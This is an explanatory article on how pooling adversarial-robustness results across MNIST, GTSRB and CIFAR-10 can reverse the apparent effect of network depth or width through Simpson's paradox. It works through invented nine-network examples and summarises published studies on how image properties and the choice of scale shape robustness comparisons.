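# Pooling Image Datasets in Studies of Neural Network Robustness

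## How combining datasets can reverse a result

A neural network that classifies images may label a photograph of a stop sign correctly, then label it a speed limit sign after someone changes each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Robustness is the ability to keep the right label under such changes. Some researchers look for more robust designs by comparing networks that differ in depth (the number of layers) or width (the number of units in each layer). The architecture effect is the change in robustness associated with a change in a network's design, such as one more layer.

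Experiments on architecture effects often use several image datasets, such as MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The easiest way to get a single estimate from all three is to put every network into the same regression. That estimate can have the opposite sign from the effect within each dataset, even when every measurement is correct.

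### Measuring robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, found by deliberate search, that makes a network misclassify the image. The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest change allowed, usually measured as the largest change to any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1, every pixel can be lightened or darkened by up to 0.1 at once. A network is robust on an image at a given ε if it assigns the correct label to every altered version within that limit.

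There are too many altered images to try them all, so researchers either attack the network or try to prove it robust. A typical attack starts from the test image, computes which change to each pixel would raise the network's error most, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, limits each pixel's total change to ε, and repeats. If the label changes, the network is not robust on that image. Otherwise, the attack may have missed a perturbation that works. To prove robustness, researchers use a verifier, a program that bounds the network's outputs over all allowed images. If these bounds show that the correct class always scores highest, no perturbation within ε can change the label. Exact verification is slow, and faster methods overestimate the range of outputs, so verifiers leave some images undecided.

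Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly even when they are perturbed, up to a stated size limit ε. Studies estimate it by attacking the images or by proving that no perturbation within the limit changes the classification. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack makes it misclassify 25 of those, and a verifier proves 50 of the other 65 safe. Robust accuracy is 65% by attack and 50% by proof. The true figure is somewhere in that range, because the remaining 15 images were neither misclassified under attack nor proved safe. Some studies instead report critical ε, the largest ε at which a given network is proved to classify a given image correctly.

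### The three datasets

MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. It is the easiest of the three datasets. Small networks get more than 99% of unaltered test images right, and researchers commonly set ε as high as 0.1 or 0.3.

CIFAR-10, a much harder dataset, has 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles, also in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers usually set ε at 2/255 or 8/255 (about 0.008 or 0.03), and even with these small limits, robust accuracy tends to be well below accuracy on unaltered images.

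GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has more than 50,000 colour photographs of road signs in 43 classes, and some classes have about ten times as many images as others. The photographs vary in size, so researchers rescale them, often to about 32 by 32 pixels. Good networks exceed 99% accuracy on the unaltered images. When the images are perturbed, accuracy on GTSRB is often between that on the other two datasets, though the order depends on the networks and on the perturbation size ε.

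These differences in level have several causes, including the images themselves and the choice of ε. The arithmetic below requires only that the differences are large.

### What a regression coefficient for depth means

The simplest summary of an architecture effect is a straight line: robust accuracy = a + b × depth. Ordinary least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. If b is 1, predicted robust accuracy is one percentage point higher for each additional layer. A coefficient for width gives the change in predicted robust accuracy per extra unit or, if the researcher has taken the logarithm of width, per doubling or some other ratio.

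The coefficient b comes from comparing different networks, not from adding layers to a network and measuring the change. It therefore measures the effect of depth only if the deeper and shallower networks are alike in everything else that affects robust accuracy, including the dataset, which has a large effect.

Results from several datasets give three different slopes relating network depth to robust accuracy. The pooled slope is fitted to the results from all datasets together, with no term for the dataset. The within-dataset slope comes from comparing networks only with others tested on the same dataset. The between-dataset slope is fitted to the dataset averages alone, using the average depth and average robust accuracy for each dataset.

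### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox is a trend in combined data that disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up. Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, gave the example that made it famous, using invented figures for 52 patients. Among the men, 8 of 13 treated patients survive (62%), compared with 4 of 7 untreated patients (57%). Among the women, 12 of 27 treated patients survive (44%), compared with 2 of 5 untreated patients (40%). Treatment is associated with better survival in both sexes, but when the sexes are combined, the survival rate is 50% for both treated patients (20 of 40) and untreated patients (6 of 12).

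The benefit disappears because men survive more often than women with or without the treatment, and men make up 13 of the 40 treated patients but 7 of the 12 untreated. The treated group would therefore have a lower survival rate even if the treatment had no effect.

Others noticed the effect before Simpson. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) credits Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 with observing that associations can vanish in this way, and Cohen and Nagel in 1934 with observing that they can change sign. Colin Blyth called the effect a "paradox" in 1972.

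Simpson added the problem of deciding whether to believe the separate tables or the combined one. He reused the patient numbers to describe a pack of 52 playing cards, some of which a baby had dirtied, and asked whether red cards are more often plain cards (as opposed to kings, queens and knaves) than black cards are. They are among the dirty cards and among the clean cards, but not in the whole pack, which obviously gives the right answer. Splitting the data is sensible for patients but not for cards, even though the numbers are the same.

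Pearl's explanation is causal. Sex affects both who receives the treatment and who survives, so a fair comparison has to hold sex fixed. In the card example, colour and rank both affect which cards get dirty, because the baby preferred red cards and court cards. Sorting the cards by this shared result creates an association between colour and rank that the full pack does not have. Under Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, an analyst should split the data by a third variable if the supposed cause does not affect that variable and splitting blocks every non-causal route between cause and outcome.

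The image dataset can be a confounder here, as sex can be in other studies. Making a network deeper does not change which dataset it is tested on, but researchers tend to choose the depth with the dataset in mind, and the dataset itself has a large effect on robust accuracy. The comparison within datasets is therefore the one to trust, as far as the dataset is concerned.

This happens in real data too. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) recounts the admissions figures of the University of California, Berkeley, for the autumn of 1973. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within individual departments there was no such pattern against women, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, a researcher who builds deep networks for the hard dataset and shallow ones for the easy dataset puts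 the deep networks at a disadvantage in the pooled results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the chance of a reversal in randomly generated tables at no more than about 3%. The entry also notes that the figure's reliability depends on its sampling assumptions. The figure may not apply to pooled image datasets, because researchers don't assign network depths to datasets at random, and it makes sense to use larger networks for harder images.

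### Where the pooled slope comes from

For slopes, the whole effect fits into one formula. Let xᵢⱼ be the depth of network i on dataset j, and yᵢⱼ its robust accuracy. Write x̄ⱼ and ȳⱼ for the averages on dataset j, x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all networks, and nⱼ for the number of networks tested on dataset j. The least-squares slope is

pooled slope = Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄)(yᵢⱼ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄)²

Now split each network's distance from the overall average into its distance from its own dataset's average and that dataset's distance from the overall average:

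xᵢⱼ − x̄ = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + (x̄ⱼ − x̄)

and do the same for y. Multiplying out gives four sums. Two of them mix a within-dataset distance with a between-dataset distance, and both are zero, because distances from a dataset's own average add up to zero on that dataset. The denominator therefore breaks into two pieces:

W = Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)², the variation in depth within datasets

B = Σnⱼ(x̄ⱼ − x̄)², the variation in depth between datasets

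The numerator breaks up in the same way, into W times the within-dataset slope plus B times the between-dataset slope. Dividing,

pooled slope = [W / (W + B)] × within-dataset slope + [B / (W + B)] × between-dataset slope

The pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two, and the weights depend only on the networks' depths. Researchers therefore fix the weights when they choose which networks to test on which dataset, before they have any results.

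*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) credits the result to the economist Yair Mundlak, who published it in 1978, and adds that applied researchers seldom fit the regression that estimates the two slopes separately. The formula is well known in fields with grouped data. *Within- and between-group regression for improving the robustness of causal claims* applies it to pupils in school classes, where the relation between IQ and achievement among classmates can differ from the relation between the class averages.

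The between-dataset slope in the formula weights each dataset by the number of networks tested on it, as *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) notes for grouped data in general. Fitting a line through the three dataset averages without these weights gives the wrong slope when the numbers of networks differ. If the regression also controls for another variable, such as width, the weights on the within- and between-dataset slopes depend on the variation in depth that width doesn't explain. Adding a control can therefore change the pooled slope even if the within- and between-dataset slopes stay the same.

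### Nine networks

The following figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Each dataset has three networks, and the harder datasets have deeper networks.

| Dataset | Depths (layers) | Robust accuracy (%) | Average depth | Average robust accuracy (%) | Slope on this dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2, 4, 6 | 90, 92, 94 | 4 | 92 | +1 |
| GTSRB | 8, 10, 12 | 68, 70, 72 | 10 | 70 | +1 |
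| CIFAR-10 | 14, 16, 18 | 46, 48, 50 | 16 | 48 | +1 |

Within each dataset, each extra layer is associated with an increase of one percentage point in robust accuracy. Across the three datasets, however, average accuracy falls from 92% to 48% as average depth rises from 4 to 16 layers. The three averages lie exactly on a line with a slope of −44/12, or about −3.67 percentage points per layer.

For the weights, the depths on each dataset lie 2 below, at and 2 above their average, which contributes 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 per dataset, so W = 24. The dataset averages lie 6 below, at and 6 above the overall average of 10, with three networks each, so B = 3 × (36 + 0 + 36) = 216. The within-dataset slope gets a weight of 24/240 = 0.1 and the between-dataset slope gets 0.9:

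pooled slope = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3.67) = −3.2

A reader who saw only the pooled regression would conclude that each extra layer lowers robust accuracy by 3.2 points. The fit would give them no reason to doubt this, since the line accounts for 84% of the variation in robust accuracy and the usual significance test gives a p-value below 0.001.

With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the pooled slope becomes negative once the between-dataset slope falls below −0.11, so even a small difference between datasets can reverse its sign. If the averages on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had differed by two points instead of 44, with GTSRB halfway between, the pooled slope would still have been slightly negative.

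The remedy for this example is a dataset indicator, a regression term that gives each dataset its own baseline. The regression is then robust accuracy = aⱼ + b × depth, with a separate aⱼ for each dataset and one shared b. For any given b, the best aⱼ makes the line pass through dataset j's average depth and accuracy, so differences between datasets no longer affect the slope. Measured from those averages, the depths are −2, 0 and 2 on every dataset, and so are the accuracies, which gives a slope of 24/24 = +1. The baselines are 88 for MNIST, 60 for GTSRB and 32 for CIFAR-10, and the model fits all nine points exactly.

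The baselines also explain the pooled slope of −3.2. They fall by 56 points while average depth rises by 12 layers, a slope of −4.67. The pooled slope is the true effect plus 0.9 times this slope, or 1 − 4.2 = −3.2. It is negative because CIFAR-10 is harder and the networks tested on it are deeper on average, so the regression counts the dataset's difficulty as an effect of depth.

The analyst can also get the same +1 by keeping a single baseline and entering each dataset's average depth as a second variable beside the depth of the network. *Fixed or Random Effects* describes this family of methods, which separate the within-group part of a variable from the between-group part. Here the coefficient on depth is +1 and the coefficient on average depth is −4.67, which is the difference between the two slopes. If the second coefficient is far from zero and average depth differs between datasets,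 the pooled slope misstates the effect within datasets.

### When every dataset gets the same depths

In a crossed design, researchers test every architecture on every dataset. If they use equal numbers of runs, baseline differences cannot cause a reversal. Every dataset then has the same average depth, so x̄ⱼ = x̄ for every j and B = 0. The between-dataset slope therefore gets no weight, and the pooled slope equals the within-dataset slope.

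When the networks on each dataset have the same average depth, a dataset's difficulty does not affect the pooled slope. If every accuracy on dataset j rises by a constant c, the numerator of the slope changes by c × Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄), where the sum runs over the networks on dataset j. This equals c × nⱼ × (x̄ⱼ − x̄), which is zero for any c when the average depths are equal. The slope would therefore be the same whether CIFAR-10 were 50 points harder than MNIST or 5 points easier. The sets of depths can differ between datasets as long as their averages are equal. For two-by-two tables, the Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the matching theorem that association cannot reverse if group membership does not correlate with treatment.

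Suppose the baselines are still 88, 60 and 32 and the effect is still +1 point a layer, but all three datasets are tested at depths 2, 4 and 6. MNIST scores 90, 92 and 94, GTSRB 62, 64 and 66, and CIFAR-10 34, 36 and 38. The pooled slope is now +1. The dataset indicator is still useful, because without it the differences between datasets count as noise. The standard error of the slope is then 5.3 points a layer, far too large to detect an effect of 1.

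This protection is also easily lost. Suppose the researchers left out the two-layer network on CIFAR-10 because they expected it to do badly, so only eight of the nine runs remain. Average depth is then 4 on MNIST and GTSRB and 5 on CIFAR-10. The between-dataset part has less than 8% of the weight, but the datasets differ so much in level that the pooled slope reverses sign, to −2.2. With a dataset indicator, the eight runs still give a slope of +1.

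A crossed design prevents confounding only by dataset. In *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials*, Fenton, Neil and Constantinou (2015) construct a trial of 800 patients in four groups of 200, balanced by sex and treatment. The drug does better overall (63% recover, against 52%) and in each sex. When the same patients are also split by age, the drug does worse by ten points in all four combinations of age and sex, because 320 of the 400 patients who took it were young. They conclude that Pearl was wrong to call the paradox resolved, since some unrecorded variable could always reverse a result. That objection seems too strong, because Pearl's rule assumes that the analyst knows the causal structure, but the practical warning is sound. If the deeper networks in a robustness study also had a different training method, testing all the networks on all three datasets would not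 separate the effect of depth from that of training.

In a balanced design, pooling two datasets cannot reverse the direction of an effect that both share, but it can change the effect's size when robust accuracy is analysed on the scale of odds, as in logistic regression. Suppose two constructed datasets have equally many images, and a deeper network raises robust accuracy from 50% to 80% on one and from 20% to 50% on the other. The odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of 4 on both. In the combined data, robust accuracy rises from 35% to 65%, which raises the odds by a factor of only about 3.4. This factor is lower than the one for either dataset, even though the design is balanced and no variable is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a peculiarity of the odds ratio, and reports an example by Greenland in which pooling halves the ratio.

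### When the slopes themselves differ

In the nine-network example, adding a layer had the same effect in every dataset, and only the baselines differed. In real studies, architecture effects may vary across datasets by more than sampling error would produce, which statisticians call heterogeneity. Heterogeneity is a separate problem from the reversal, and a dataset indicator does not solve it.

Simpson distinguished two cases. In the first, two attributes are positively associated in one group and negatively associated in another, so they can look unrelated in the combined data. He took this to be well known. His own example was "a more curious case", in which both groups show the same kind of association but the combined data do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same distinction. An effect that varies with the group does not produce the paradox unless group membership also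 correlates with the supposed cause.

In another constructed case, the networks have depths 2, 4 and 6 on every dataset, and an extra layer adds a point on MNIST, changes nothing on GTSRB and subtracts a point on CIFAR-10. The pooled slope is zero. It stays zero with a dataset indicator, because the indicator gives each dataset its own level but still fits a single slope to all three. Zero is the correct average of the three effects, but it poorly describes the effect of depth on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

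Least squares does not weight the datasets equally when it averages their slopes. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) sets out the general result that a regression with controls returns a weighted average of the effects in the different groups, with more weight where the variable of interest varies more. Suppose MNIST has networks of depth 2, 10 and 18 and a slope of +1, while GTSRB and CIFAR-10 each have depths 8, 10 and 12 and a slope of −1. Average depth is 10 on all three, so the reversal described earlier does not occur. The squared deviations from that average sum to 128 on MNIST and 8 on each of the others, so the shared slope is (128 − 8 − 8)/144 = +0.78. The regression shows a clear benefit from depth because the MNIST networks cover a wider range of depths, even though depth does harm on two of the three datasets and the plain average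 of the slopes is −0.33. Giving each dataset its own slope as well as its own baseline avoids this, but each slope is then estimated from only the three networks tested on that dataset.

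## The same networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the constructed examples above, MNIST's baseline was 56 points higher than CIFAR-10's. Real gaps can be nearly as large even when researchers train the same architecture on both datasets, because robustness depends on the images and the task as well as the network.

### Three architectures on two datasets

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, trained three architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10: LeNet, a small convolutional network; ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network; and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units and a parameter count of the same order as ResNet50's. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 by 32 pixels and converted them to three colour channels so that each network could take images from both datasets. They trained 20 copies of each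 architecture on each dataset, using the same 20 sets of random starting weights and the same training settings for both datasets. None of the networks had any defence against attack.

They then attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the network's error. They used nine values of ε between 0 and 0.3. Accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) was about 99% on MNIST but peaked at around 80% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, so comparing raw accuracy under attack would have favoured MNIST from the start. They therefore divided by clean accuracy. If f(ε) is accuracy at limit ε, their measure is

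R = [1 / (0.3 × f(0))] × ∫ f(ε) dε, with the integral running from 0 to 0.3

R is the average accuracy over the whole range of ε, as a share of clean accuracy. It equals 1 if the attack has no effect and approaches 0 if the network misclassifies almost everything throughout the range. The fully trained networks had these average scores:

| Architecture | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
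| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 |
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.034 |

The least robust architecture on MNIST did better than the most robust one on CIFAR-10. Scores were also significantly higher on MNIST at every earlier stage of training tested, except for ResNet50 after the first epoch (one pass through the training images), when it scored 0.243 on MNIST and 0.222 on CIFAR-10. By the tenth epoch, its scores were 0.375 and 0.073. The measure may explain the exception. A network that gives every image the same label has 10% accuracy at any ε, so its R is 1, and a barely trained network can score well for a similar reason.

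Kunhardt and colleagues averaged each digit with a CIFAR-10 picture, pixel by pixel, to separate the effect of the images from that of the task. They trained some networks to name the digit in the blend and others to name the object. Fully trained ResNet50 networks scored 0.296 on digits and 0.084 on objects, so the task matters even when the images are nearly the same. The images matter too, since ResNet50 scored 0.572 on unblended digits.

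The architectures rank in the same order on both datasets in the table, but the order depends on how long the networks train. Kunhardt and colleagues describe ResNet50 as the most robust architecture at every stage of training, but in their results LeNet scored higher than ResNet50 on MNIST after 1, 10, 25 and 50 epochs. The attack is also weak because it takes only one step, so the scores are best read as upper limits. A stronger attack could change the size of the gap between the datasets.

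### Changing the pixels but not the labels

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in so many ways that a direct comparison can't show which difference matters. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed only the pixel values. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, while CIFAR-10 pixels take the full range of values. They made MNIST more like CIFAR-10 by smoothing it: each pixel took the average value of its neighbourhood if that was higher than its own, which gave the strokes grey edges. They made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST by saturating it, with the formula

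new value = ½ + ½ × sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p)

where x is the old pixel value and p the saturation level. Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, and higher levels push pixels towards 0 or 1. At level 8, for example, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.83. People can still recognise the digits and objects, so the labels stay the same.

They trained new networks on each version, using two standard architectures, LeNet5 for MNIST and a 28-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10. Some networks had standard training and others had adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has just altered. The table gives robust accuracy for the adversarially trained networks, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

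| Images | Clean accuracy, standard training (%) | Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original (level 2) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
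| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Clean accuracy on these CIFAR-10 versions varies by about two points with standard training, while robust accuracy varies by 46 points. At much higher saturation the images do lose information, and clean accuracy falls to 80% when every pixel value is 0 or 1.

The black-and-white digits show why pixel values matter. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes the attack, so a network that learned to do this would be as accurate under attack as without it. Rounding would not work on grey pixels near 0.5, which the attacker can push to either side. Robustness was also easier to prove on the black-and-white digits. Using one verification-based training method, Ding and colleagues proved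 all but 3% of the black-and-white test images safe, while 38% of the original digits remained unproved or misclassified.

They also give a mathematical example in which clean accuracy is perfect but robustness can be high or almost zero, depending on how the images are labeled. Suppose an image consists of d random pixels and its label depends only on whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5. An attacker can change the label only if that pixel is within ε of 0.5, which happens in a fraction 2ε of images. Now suppose the label depends on whether the average brightness exceeds 0.5. The average of many random pixels is nearly always close to 0.5, so a small change to every pixel is enough to change the label. The fraction of vulnerable images is then at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). With 784 pixels, as in an MNIST image, and ε = 0.1, 20% of images are vulnerable under the first rule and at least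 97% under the second.

Two simple explanations for the results on real images failed, and Ding and colleagues did not settle on a cause. Pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room, but letting the attack go outside that range lowered robust accuracy by at most two points. Saturation also moves the classes further apart, but robust accuracy still ranged from 90% to 99% across three versions of MNIST matched on the distance between classes.

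A dataset can be harder to classify without making robustness harder to achieve. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, networks reached 92.7% clean accuracy with standard training and 65.3% robust accuracy with adversarial training. Reducing the pictures to outlines lowered clean accuracy to 88.3% but raised robust accuracy to 86.6%.

The pixel values can even determine whether a change in architecture raises or lowers robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 network four times as wide, robust accuracy fell from 45.5% to 43.2% on the original images but rose from 74.9% to 78.1% on images at saturation level 8. They tested 14 levels of saturation, and the wider network did worse on the seven lowest and better on the seven highest. They give only one figure for each combination of width and saturation, but chance is unlikely to produce such a regular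 pattern. On the original images, the extra width raised robust accuracy on the training set from 50% to 90%, so the wider network seems to have overfitted.

### Contrast, image size and distance to the boundary

*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) examines two other properties of images on five datasets, using the same four limits, from 2/255 to 16/255. Pan and Zufelt halved the contrast of MNIST and retrained the network. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 98.0%, but accuracy under attack was 7 to 8 points lower at 2/255 and, for one attack, 33 points lower at 16/255. They suggest that high contrast makes the important features easier to recognise. Another, simpler reason is that halving the contrast halves the differences between pixels but leaves ε unchanged, so a limit of 2/255 on the low-contrast images is equivalent to 4/255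 on the originals.

The effect of image size depended on the dataset. Without a defence, MNIST networks were nearly always most robust on digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, networks were most robust on the original 32 by 32 images. Pan and Zufelt think the smaller versions had lost too much of the detail needed to tell the classes apart. When they added defences that compress or smooth the image before classification, larger images tended to do better at small ε.

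Robust training also needs more images than ordinary training. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of 77 papers, concludes that the number required depends on the data's dimensionality and distribution. CIFAR-10 is a smaller dataset than MNIST, even though each of its images has 3,072 pixel values, compared with 784 for MNIST.

More recent measurements show a similar gap between the two datasets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest change to each test image that would change the label a network gives it, measuring length as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With standard training, changes of length 0.25 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.9%, but it took changes of length 2 to reduce accuracy on MNIST to 1.8%. With adversarial training, changes of length 2 left 2.7% accuracy on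 CIFAR-10 and 69% on MNIST.

The eightfold difference in length understates the difference per pixel value, because CIFAR-10 images have more values to change. If the change is spread evenly across the image, a length of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 changes each value by about 0.0045, while a length of 2 on MNIST changes each by about 0.071, roughly 16 times as much. Part of the gap may come from architecture, since Paiton and colleagues used MNIST to check that their findings held on a second dataset, not to compare identical networks. That part is probably small, because when they compared a ResNet-50 with a much larger network on CIFAR-10, the training method affected boundary distance far more than the architecture did.

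### Different limits, floors and ceilings

Researchers seldom use the same ε for both datasets. The usual limit is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, nearly ten times smaller, for CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues cite robust accuracies of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 for adversarially trained networks at these limits, so the MNIST network was almost twice as accurate against much larger changes. The CIFAR-10 figure is old, and Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured up to 61% with later training methods and the same type of attack in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*.

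Researchers have good reasons to use different limits. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can turn every pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 to the same grey, which would wipe out much of a typical photograph but leave the black and white parts of a digit at least 0.4 apart. The different limits make the scores hard to compare, though. Gains of one point per layer on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have the same unit but measure resistance to different attacks. A dataset indicator removes the difference in level, but it can't show whether a difference in slope comes from the images or from ε, because the two always change together. To find out, researchers have to test each dataset at several limits.

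Scores near 100% also leave little room for a better architecture to show its advantage. Ding and colleagues trained LeNet5 at one eighth of its normal width and at full width. The full-width network's robust accuracy was 3.6 points higher on black-and-white MNIST (98.1% compared with 94.5%) and 23.4 points higher on MNIST smoothed over 5 pixels (89.6% compared with 66.2%). The second gain is more than six times as large, but the share of images that the network got wrong under attack fell by similar factors, 2.9 and 3.3. Differences between classes also shrink when accuracy is near 100%. In Tian and colleagues' results, overall robust accuracy on MNIST was above 95% and the most and least robust digits were at most 6 points apart, while the gaps reached 40 to 50 points on four harder datasets, including CIFAR-10.

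The same thing happens when accuracy is near zero. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, Pan and Zufelt's attacks reduced undefended networks to between 0 and 3.1% accuracy at every image size, and they declined to infer a trend from those figures. A dataset with results like these contributes a slope close to zero to a pooled analysis. That slope could easily be mistaken for evidence that architecture makes no difference, when the test was too severe to detect a difference.

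### Putting the scores on one scale

Using a common ε for both datasets gives every pixel the same maximum change. But the same limit can be more disruptive on one dataset than on the other, as the contrast experiment shows, so a limit that is informative on one may put results on the other near their floor or ceiling. Kunhardt and colleagues used the range from 0 to 0.3 for both, although only the first tenth of that range lies within the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They estimated the area under the curve by joining the measured points with straight lines, and their smallest non-zero ε was 0.0125. A network that got everything wrong from that point on would still score 0.021, so the fully connected network's 0.034 on CIFAR-10 is close to the lowest possible score.

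A normalised curve such as R removes differences in clean accuracy and uses results from many limits instead of one, but it no longer shows how many images a network classifies correctly. It can also reverse a comparison between architectures, because it divides each network's results by that network's own clean accuracy. The narrowest of Ding and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had 57.1% clean accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy, and one four times as wide had 78.4% and 45.5%. The wider network's robust accuracy is 10.5 points higher, but it keeps only 58% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 61% for the narrow one. Kunhardt and colleagues warn that their measure would mislead if the datasets had different levels of chance accuracy. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have 10 classes each, but only about 2% on GTSRB, which has 43.

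Standardising within each dataset means subtracting the dataset's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores. This removes differences between datasets in level and spread, and keeps the relative distances between networks within each dataset. However, the unit then depends on which networks the researcher tested, so adding one very poor network makes the differences between the others look smaller. If robust accuracy is centred within each dataset, depth needs to be centred too. In the nine-network example, centring accuracy but not depth gives a pooled slope of 0.1, although the slope within every dataset is 1.

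Ranks keep only the order of the networks on each dataset. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the ranks if it preserves that order, so differences in ε conventions matter less, and a single extreme score has little influence. However, a gap of 0.1 points counts as much as a gap of 30 if no other network lies in between. Near a floor or ceiling, the order may be mostly noise.

Log ratios preserve proportional differences, so doubling a score counts the same wherever it starts. They suit quantities such as critical ε, which has no ceiling at 100%. For robust accuracy, they exaggerate small differences near zero, where going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%, and they are undefined at zero. The result also depends on whether the ratio is of correct answers or errors. In the LeNet5 example above, full width multiplied correct answers by 1.04 on the black-and-white digits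 and 1.35 on the smoothed ones, although the ratios for errors were similar for the two sets.

The choice can change whether architecture appears to have a larger effect with MNIST or with CIFAR-10. The next table compares ResNet50 with the fully connected network, using the R scores given earlier.

| Scale | ResNet50's advantage on MNIST | ResNet50's advantage on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in R | 0.259 | 0.105 |
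| Difference in standard deviations | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Difference in rank | 2 places | 2 places |
| Ratio of R | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural log of the ratio | 0.60 | 1.40 |

The effect is about two and a half times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10 when measured by simple difference, but more than twice as large on CIFAR-10 when measured by log ratio. Standardising makes the two effects look almost equal, but with three networks that is almost inevitable, because the best and worst of three scores are always between 1.73 and 2 standard deviations apart.

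ResNet50 is better in every row. When two networks have one score each, any scale that rises with the score gives the same direction of effect, as long as the same conversion applies to both. When a slope is fitted to several networks, the conversion can change its sign if robustness goes up and down as depth increases. A researcher can say whether an effect varies between datasets, and by how much, only after choosing a scale.

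## Width, depth and model size: effects that change with the dataset

No published study seems to fit a single regression of robustness on architecture to pooled results from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, then compare its coefficients with those from separate fits for each dataset. One may exist, since such a regression could easily be in an appendix.

Some studies that use all three datasets can't support the comparison because they use a different network for each dataset. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which searches networks for the components behind their behaviour, uses a fully connected network with 31 neurons for MNIST, a convolutional network with 48 filters for GTSRB and a residual network with 72 filters for CIFAR-10. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also uses separate networks, and sets ε at 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB but at 0.001 for CIFAR-10, whose network was not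 very robust. Neither paper was designed to measure an architecture effect. A reader who collected such results to estimate one would have only one network per dataset, so the pooled slope would be the between-dataset slope, and a dataset indicator would absorb every difference between the networks.

The evidence on width, depth and size therefore comes from experiments on one dataset at a time, and from a few that test the same designs on two or three. (The evaluation of 6,466 architectures from a collection called NAS-Bench-201 is a much larger crossed design, but it leaves out MNIST and GTSRB.)

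### Small networks on three datasets

Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, trained 26 small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to try to replicate Madry and colleagues' finding that larger networks are more robust. The networks had between about 10,000 and a million parameters, and none was adversarially trained. He trained each network five times and attacked it with the one-step fast gradient sign method and with a 20-step attack. His main measure was the average of clean and robust accuracy.

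This average rose with the number of parameters on all three datasets. Robust accuracy levelled off among the larger networks, and some large networks did worse than smaller ones. Borji charts the trends without giving coefficients, so his results support a trend in the same direction on each dataset but can't show whether the slopes are equal.

Part of the trend comes from clean accuracy. A larger network that classifies unaltered images better scores higher on his measure even if attacks harm it just as much. When Borji divided each network's results by its clean accuracy, the upward trend was weaker but still there.

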